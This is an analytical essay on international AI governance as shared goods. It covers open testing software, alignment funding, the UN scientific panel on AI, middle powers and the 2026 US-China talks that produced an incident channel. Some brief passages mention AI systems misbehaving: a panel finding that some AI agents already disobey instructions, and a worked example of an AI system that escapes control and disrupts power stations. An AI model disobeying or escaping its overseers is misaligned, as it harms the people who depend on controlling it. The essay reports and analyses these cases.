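In May 2024 Britain's AI institute released Inspect, open evaluation software to which others can add their own tests. The institute, whose forerunner had started with £100 million of public money, wrote the software for its own work, so giving it away cost little extra.

Inspect has the clearest record of American use. In January 2025 the US government's testing institute, now called CAISI, published a version of a test for AI agent hijacking that runs on Inspect. METR later moved its time-horizon measurements to Inspect as well. Chinese laboratories can download it without permission, so their use is hard to count, but no Chinese regulator is known to rely on it. Even the American use shows only that engineers found the tool convenient, since CAISI can also run Inspect on a Chinese model and publish the result as a reason to buy American.

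The same British institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began with £15 million from a group that included Canada's AI institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charities. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, and the total had reached £27 million. Britain's early payment may have attracted the later money, as a large first gift does in charity campaigns. But OpenAI and Microsoft already fund safety research, so some of their contribution may have replaced grants they would have made elsewhere. Neither the US nor the Chinese government was among the funders.

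Singapore began with AI Verify, which its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), introduced in 2022 to help companies check their AI systems against common principles such as fairness. In 2023 IMDA moved the work into a non-profit foundation, with Google, IBM and Microsoft among the leading members. Project Moonshot followed in 2024 with tests for language models. In October 2023 IMDA and the American standards agency, NIST, published a guide that matched AI Verify's checks to NIST's own guidelines on AI risk, so a company could use much of the same work for both. The guide is a modest example of a great power's agency adapting to a smaller state's public good.

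Switzerland paid for an AI model called Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025 with open weights and a full account of the training data. The wider research programme behind it had 20 million Swiss francs for four years, plus time on a public supercomputer. Running the model also costs money each time somebody uses it. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, describe how suppliers in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia pooled computing power so that people anywhere could use Apertus without charge.

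Apertus is useful to a university or a small government that wants a model it can inspect. The United States and China have stronger models of their own, so neither has much reason to adopt it. Taylor and Tan admit that middle powers must close the gap with the leading models, and propose an "Airbus for AI", a joint laboratory that would build open models as European governments once built a rival to Boeing. They estimate that participating companies and laboratories could move up to 70 percent of their spending on basic training to other work. But the comparison also shows the idea's limits, because Airbus gave Europe independence and good aircraft but also led to a 17-year trade dispute with the United States.

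### A network that dropped the word "safety"

Several governments set up institutes to test AI models after the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 ten of them formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. American, British and Singaporean specialists led the network's first joint exercise, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model to find out why institutes might get different results from the same test.

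In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name suited the American government, which had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute that June. If the change helped keep the United States in the network, it was probably worth making, since the testing could continue under either name.

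China has never been a member of the network. The network's published methods are public goods, but its meetings and unpublished results are a club good shared by the United States and friendly countries. This fits the prediction by Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, that cooperation would go deepest among like-minded allies and that bodies with broader membership would find less common ground.

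Kerry and colleagues nevertheless prefer many overlapping bodies to a single world regulator, because if one fails, the others can continue. The American record since then partly supports them, as the United States stopped backing the safety report but stayed in the network. But having many bodies also lets each power choose the ones its rival has not joined. If they do, no body has to settle anything between the two.

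### From one funder to the United Nations

The UN created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give every country a stake in the science. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 experts serving three-year terms in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. The panel does not cover military AI, which is much of what the United States and China fear from each other.

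Governments disagreed about how much control to keep over the UN's AI panel. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The panel has no council of states like the one Morse and colleagues had proposed, and governments do not approve its text. It therefore works quickly, but states have less ownership of its conclusions.

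In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the experts to its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China's delegate asked the panel to make help for countries with less AI capacity a "core issue". China was therefore partly supporting a different agenda, which also features in the cooperation organisation it is setting up.

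The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members include two Americans and two Chinese, first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. By comparison, the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment. The AI panel (2026) found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and found evidence that some already don't. It also estimated that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent.

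The report went to a meeting of UN members in Geneva that month. The United States had voted against the panel but still took part at a working level, sending a White House adviser who spoke about economic growth and the adoption of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* recounts that ten months earlier, the United States had opposed all multilateral initiatives on governing AI. Sending a speaker softened that position slightly, but nothing suggests that the panel's findings caused the change.

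### Who pays for the panel

The panel has no published budget. The General Assembly asked the UN to support it "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, which were to be made public. In its preliminary report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy started with money from eBay's founder, but does not list what each gave.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that donors' names alone cannot show whether donors influence the panel's work. They want the panel to publish the amounts given, any conditions attached and each member's interests, and to set up a committee that can exclude members from decisions where they have a conflict of interest. They find no evidence that donors control the panel. They also object that the panel warns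 about AI companies assessing their own models, but relies heavily on figures from those companies and groups close to them.

They also recommend a common fund, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular finding. This would make influence harder, but it wouldn't make the money secure, because every country has reason to leave any shortfall to others. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, depends on such a fund. In 2025 it received 3.8 million Swiss francs and spent 6.9 million, which left 14.7 million in reserve. At that rate the reserve would run out in less than five years.

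### Does private money avoid suspicion?

Foundations cannot use military force or export controls to pressure a state, but they can pay for work that a government has abandoned or considers too sensitive. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) urged foundations to use this freedom to start an international AI body without waiting for a treaty. The body would bring officials together, develop good practices and publish what it learned while governments worked out what should replace it.

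Harris and Deb estimated that private American foundations had granted more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. That was enough to fund a small institution, but the idea has remained a proposal. Such an institution would still have had to win China's support. They thought that rules against deepfakes could be common ground, but wrote that China's overall approach was no model for democracies.

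Current AI, a foundation that France and its partners launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, started with $400 million in commitments and hopes to reach $2.5 billion within five years. Its backers include governments, charities, Google and Salesforce. It pays for open data and tools that serve the public, so most of its work has little to do with restraint between great powers.

Private money may only change the source of suspicion, because much of the wealth behind AI philanthropy comes from technology companies. Harris and Deb's proposal had a similar problem, since Deb worked at Omidyar Network, a likely funder of the proposed body. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties give a government an easy reason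 to dismiss findings it dislikes, though they do not prove that anyone changed a finding. Critics may also have trouble avoiding the same donors. The website that published Tucker and colleagues' article disclosed that it, too, has received Omidyar money.

The Chinese government does not see American foundations as neutral either. Since 2017 Chinese law has required foreign non-profits to register with the police or get permission for temporary work in China. A donor from Singapore or Switzerland might face less political distrust, but would need the same approval. Private money probably helps most where the funder's influence is easy to limit, as with software that anyone can copy. It probably helps less with a panel whose authority depends on people believing it is independent of its funders.

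### Paying for unofficial talks

Private meetings between experts need less public trust than a scientific panel does, and they are cheap. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* describes a $100,000 grant for talks that the Brookings Institution organised between American and Chinese specialists on military AI. Another grant, of €115,000, paid for meetings in Thailand on how AI might help someone make a biological weapon. A Chinese arms control association helped organise them.

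Founders Pledge, which advises donors, expects such talks to correct false beliefs, maintain contacts when governments change, and provide a way to communicate in a crisis. It acknowledges that participants may lie or spy, and suggests meeting in third countries and asking for evidence. It also considers whether news of a rival's progress could speed up a race, but concludes that more information is generally better, because a government that knows little will prepare for the worst.

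That conclusion is too general, because in the race models described earlier, rivals may cut back on safety when they learn that the race is close. Organisers can reduce this danger by limiting discussion to accidents, safeguards and emergency contacts, and leaving out the capabilities of each side's newest AI systems.

Founders Pledge credits the Pugwash Conferences, unofficial Cold War meetings of scientists, with leading to the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Fallout from nuclear tests and the Cuban missile crisis were stronger causes, though the scientists may well have made agreement easier. Even a small chance that talks on AI would help in the same way could be worth a few hundred thousand dollars. These talks would be more useful if they included people the current American government listens to, and Founders Pledge itself sees a shortage of right-of-centre Americans in them.

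### Can a middle power stand between the rivals?

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, makes the most ambitious case for the role smaller states can play. Nobody fully understands how a large AI model reaches its answers, and states and companies keep much of what is known secret. Governments must therefore rely on audits and certificates, much as drug regulators rely on trials without knowing exactly how every drug works. Tran argues that if the United States and China cannot check each other's claims, a technically able third country can certify those claims or translate one side's rules for the other.

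Tran finds three versions of this role. South Korea delays choosing a side, Singapore works with each power on selected subjects, and India tries to change what the negotiations are about. Tran does not offer a complete causal theory, and the cases support some parts of the argument better than others.

South Korea acted mainly to protect its own industry. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States for its defence. When Washington restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China, South Korea obtained exemptions for the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix. In 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. The exemptions gave the two companies more time, but they did not bring the United States and China any closer, and Washington could end them on its own.

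India has had more success in shaping what governments say about AI. Tran credits it with moving the G20's discussion of AI toward development and inclusion in 2023. In February 2026, both the United States and China endorsed the declaration from India's AI summit, which called for secure and trustworthy AI. The two countries endorsed few other AI texts in common that year, but the declaration was so general that neither government had to change anything.

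Singapore comes closest to the role that Tran describes. The steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* included researchers from Berkeley, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, as well as the head of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of American companies. Four of the seven people in its secretariat came from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). But governments are harder to bring together than scientists. Axios (2025) reported that Singaporean policymakers and members of China's AI safety institute spoke at an event on limits for AI during the UN's September 2025 meetings, but no American official did.

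None of Tran's cases involves a third country certifying an American system for Beijing or a Chinese one for Washington. Such a certifier would need access to closely guarded models, and both governments would have to believe it was neutral. In the earlier detection example, an inspector who catches 90 percent of cheating lowers required trust to 58 percent. If a government thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the inspector would cover for its rival, the effective detection rate falls to 72 percent and required trust rises to 74 percent. If it thinks the chance is even, the effective rate falls to 45 percent and racing is the better choice even against a trusted rival.

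A middle power that depends on one side for its defence or exports will struggle to remove such doubts. It could start by testing models whose weights are already public. Singapore, for example, could test American and Chinese open models by the same method without either government's permission, and anyone who suspected bias could repeat the tests.

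## What did the United States and China do in 2026, and did shared goods play a part?

The United States and China supply AI goods too, mostly to other countries. In 2026 they competed for partners and customers abroad while restarting official talks with each other about AI risks. In those talks, they agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. It is much less clear whether any shared good helped lead to that agreement.

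### What each power offers

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at Shanghai's annual AI conference. At the next conference, in July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed up to it. Asia Times describes China's partners as mainly from the Global South. The signatories make up about 15 percent of the UN's membership and do not include the United States.

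China proposed the organisation for three purposes: joint innovation, help for developing countries that lack AI skills and equipment, and coordination of rules and technical standards. Only the last directly concerns safety, and none involves limits on leading developers. China also offered Shanghai as the headquarters.

The organisation offers a mix of public and private goods, though Chinese officials call it an "international public good". Any country can copy a published rule or an open model. A place on a training course is a private good, though the person who takes it can teach others. In 2024 China promised developing countries ten AI workshops by the end of 2025. In November 2026 its president, Xi Jinping, announced another $20 million for cooperation among Asia-Pacific economies on subjects including AI, clean energy and small businesses, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs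 at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The $20 million is a twentieth of what Current AI's backers committed at its launch.

A government with few AI specialists can benefit from a free model or a course in Shanghai whatever China's motives, and joining gives it a say in rules that richer countries have mostly written without such governments. Beijing presents the organisation as a remedy for inequality, and Li warned in 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Western critics see an attempt to spread Chinese technical standards, censorship and surveillance, and to make members dependent on Chinese suppliers. The concern about dependence is most convincing for equipment and services that need constant upkeep. It is weaker for open models, because a member that has downloaded one can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing.

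The United States mainly offers things that customers pay for. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Companies propose the packages, and the government can support them with loans and diplomacy. In its AI plan, published the same month, the administration said one aim was to keep allies from depending on a rival's technology.

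Alongside this programme, the United States has refused to accept international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump likewise said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", though he also said that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management.

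Chips are excludable, so they give their supplier more leverage than an open model does. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A third country that hosts such a data centre has to take account of the American rule even if it disagrees with it.

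### Rivals who compete to give

In *Exit from Hegemony* (2020), the political scientists Alexander Cooley and Daniel Nexon argue that a dominant state gets much of its influence from being the only good source of loans, weapons or protection. Once a second supplier appears, weaker states can bargain for better terms or leave. In 2009, for example, Kyrgyzstan announced that it would close an American air base after Russia promised it about $2 billion in aid and loans. The United States kept the base by agreeing to pay $60 million a year in rent, up from about $17 million.

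A country that wants only the good itself can pay less when another country pays for it. Competition for followers can reverse this crowding out, because each country then has a reason to pay more when its rival pays. Smaller countries may therefore get more training, cheaper equipment and better free models than either power would supply alone.

Whether the world gains as much as the suppliers spend depends on the good. Two open models are useful to everybody, since a country can run both, but a common system for certifying AI models becomes more valuable as more countries join. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each of ten countries gains 1 for every country in its system, including itself.

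| | Members | Total gain, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| One system that everybody joins | 10 | 100 |
| Two systems that ignore each other | 5 and 5 | 50 |
| Two systems that accept each other's certificates | 5 and 5 | 100 |
| One system that leaves three countries out | 7 | 49 |

Splitting into two clubs halves the gain, even though two powers are paying. Two rival clubs still do slightly better than a single system that leaves three countries out, which could happen if its one supplier had little reason to recruit them. The best practical outcome is probably two systems made compatible afterwards, as happened with GPS and BeiDou. Engineers from both powers would have to talk, but neither power would have to join the other's organisation.

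Rival suppliers may also compete by asking less of their customers. Chinese lenders have often attracted governments by setting fewer conditions on how they govern than the World Bank does. Similarly, an AI supplier that requires customers to guard a model against theft or report accidents might lose the sale to a rival that requires neither. Protection against theft is a weakest-link good, so a few sales without such requirements could undo the protection secured in many others. This prediction comes from other markets, and AI exports are too new to test it.

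### Influence through open models

Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have released many of their models with open weights. In September 2025 the US government's testing body, CAISI, reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. Download counts include people who try a model only once, so they are only a rough guide to influence.

Nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, so its influence comes from habit rather than pressure. Engineers learn how the model works and companies build products on it, which gives both some reason to choose the same developer's next version. The model also reflects its developer's choices, including how it answers political questions, although skilled users can retrain it.

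The American plan of July 2025 used similar reasoning. It called for leading open models from American developers because such models could become world standards and so had strategic value. The success of Chinese open models was probably one reason for the plan's position. If so, one power's freely available goods affected the other's policy by making it compete harder.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

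American and Chinese officials had held one round of talks on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in 2026.

| 2026 | Place | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Beijing | Agreement to hold talks between the two governments |
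| 20 September | New York | American proposal for incident alerts |
| 23–25 September | Washington | Agreement on a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November | Shenzhen | A promise, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions |

A few days after the May summit, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China and the United States had agreed to hold a government-level dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By July the two governments were planning a September meeting on the risks from their most powerful models, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

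Trade officials took charge of the AI talks. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai explained that the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable channel, whereas earlier talks had gone through diplomats and scientists. It predicted that the new talks would lean toward export controls and the governance of models. However, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident alert plan in New York, while export controls on chips were not on the agenda. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

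Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. According to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised to hold the next exchange by November. It also announced a two-way channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reported the dialogue and the channel, but used the term "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

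On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) noted that Trump had agreed to the alert system in September but was reluctant to add new safeguards that might make the United States lose its lead. A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

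Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He also gave a narrower version, in which no major military operation should begin without a human involved. A drone that chose its own target in a small clash would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's more general call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention a military promise. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither government had explained how the promise would work.

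It is uncertain whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a separate session on AI or a working incident channel. Officials may have met quietly, or the leaders' meeting may have counted as the promised exchange, as IANS read the White House's wording in September. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

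### Why the two governments talked

In May, the American and Chinese leaders agreed to hold talks, two months before China signed up 28 partners in Shanghai, so the signing cannot explain the original decision. Chinese state media and commentators nevertheless credited China's supply of shared goods for the talks. As Asia Times summarised their view, Washington asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after the signing. That would mean a good supplied by one power had brought the other into talks. The Shanghai organisation might have made Washington keener, since China had been promoting it for a year.

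Trade bargaining explains the timing better. Trade officials ran the talks, and AI was one of several subjects, along with tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the extension among the results of the first two summits. There is little sign of a direct exchange of AI safety for chips, though. The New York talks did not cover the chip controls, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though the United States had tightened them three days earlier.

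Both leaders also benefited from having something to announce. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the year's three summits, while Xi had strengthened his position in the world. An incident channel is a convenient result for such a meeting because it sounds responsible and requires neither side to slow down.

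Security incidents are another possible cause. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in attacks on about thirty organisations. Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) reports concern on both sides about hacking and biological weapons. These worries could explain why the two governments chose an incident channel, but neither has named an event that led to it. According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), some former American officials gave a less cooperative reason for talking, which is that Washington would learn more about China's advances and weaknesses.

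The public record gives the least support to the idea that shared scientific evidence played a part. Both governments now say that humans must stay in control of AI, which is also a theme of international scientific reports. But the United States had declined to back the International AI Safety Report and voted against the UN panel in the same year, so those reports are unlikely to have brought it to the talks. Unofficial meetings are a more likely route for scientific influence. Brookings' account draws on seven years of private talks between American and Chinese specialists, which is long enough to have made some ideas familiar to officials on both sides.

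The content of the agreement fits best with each side's direct interest in being warned. A government can want a call when a rival's AI system goes wrong without trusting that rival or caring about the rest of the world. But if that interest were very strong, the two governments would probably have settled quickly who answers the call. Most likely, both had a modest interest in being warned and reached an agreement because they needed results from their scheduled summits.

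### What would show that a shared good mattered

The clearest evidence that a shared good influenced either government would be an official document citing it as a reason for a change of position. For example, American or Chinese officials who had opposed an incident channel might cite a published test of an AI model when they agreed to one. It would also be evidence if the two governments defined a serious incident in words taken from an outside report or database, or agreed to run the same open test on their models and compare results.

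None of this has appeared in the public accounts of the 2026 talks. The planned exchange of testing methods comes closest. Software such as Britain's Inspect would suit the exchange well because both sides can already download it, but officials could also just read prepared statements to each other.

This silence is only moderate evidence that shared goods played no part. Governments rarely credit foreigners for ideas, and negotiators may have relied on a private paper or a conversation in a third country. Some of the evidence about Soviet motives for accepting seismic stations in 1986 comes from internal party decisions, which outsiders could not read at the time. Records of the 2026 talks may eventually show a similar influence. For now, funders have no evidence that would convince a sceptic that their report or test brought Washington and Beijing together.

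### A channel for two, with benefits for others

The incident channel is a club good because only two governments can use it, but other countries still benefit. If a warning stops the United States and China from mistaking an accident for an attack, every country is safer from a war between them. And if a warning helps China contain a rogue program quickly, the program has less time to spread elsewhere.

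A selfish government may have reason to warn its rival if the rival is likely to believe the warning. Suppose an American AI system escapes control and disrupts Chinese power stations. Without a warning, there is a 10 percent chance that China takes the disruption for an attack and retaliates, doing 100 units of harm to the United States. A warning that China believes cuts that chance to 2 percent, which reduces the expected harm by 8 units. If the embarrassment and the exposure of secrets do 5 units of harm, the United States gains from warning only if the chance of being believed is above 62.5 percent. China would have some reason for doubt, because a real attacker could also call its attack an accident.

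The benefit to third countries is less reliable. If an escaped program reached hospitals in Kenya, neither power would have to tell the Kenyan government, and both might prefer to keep it quiet. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until instruments in Sweden detected the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted a convention requiring states to report such accidents to any country that might be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined. A similar rule for AI would turn part of the private warning into a public good, though it would probably have to cover fewer details than the two powers share with each other.

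A third party cannot buy a seat on the channel, but it could pay for things that make the channel work better:

- **A common scale of severity.** Nuclear regulators grade accidents from 1 to 7, so a single number tells foreigners roughly how bad one is. AI has no agreed equivalent, and the thresholds for an American or Chinese alert are still unclear. Specialists from both countries could draft a scale in a neutral place and leave it for the governments to adopt.
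- **Ways to make a warning believable.** Technicians could agree in advance which computer records a government would send with an alert, and how to remove secrets from them. In the example above, raising the chance of belief from 50 to 70 percent would be enough to make warning worthwhile.
- **Practice.** Retired officials and engineers could rehearse invented incidents and report what went wrong. This would cost little more than the unofficial talks that donors already fund.
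- **Reliable equipment.** The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, runs a project called CATALINK to build a global communications system that keeps working in a crisis.
- **Warnings for everyone else.** A smaller state could host a service that passes non-secret alerts to countries outside the channel, using the same scale.

The severity scale and the rehearsals probably offer the most for the money. They address what the two governments have left open, and they would still be useful if the official dialogue stopped. The equipment is less urgent because the two governments can already telephone each other, and only they can decide whether to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and the Chinese side declined. *Before the first AI crisis*, an article by three analysts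 at the institute (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), makes the same point in its full title, which calls for "a habit of talking". A donor can pay for meetings where such a habit might form.
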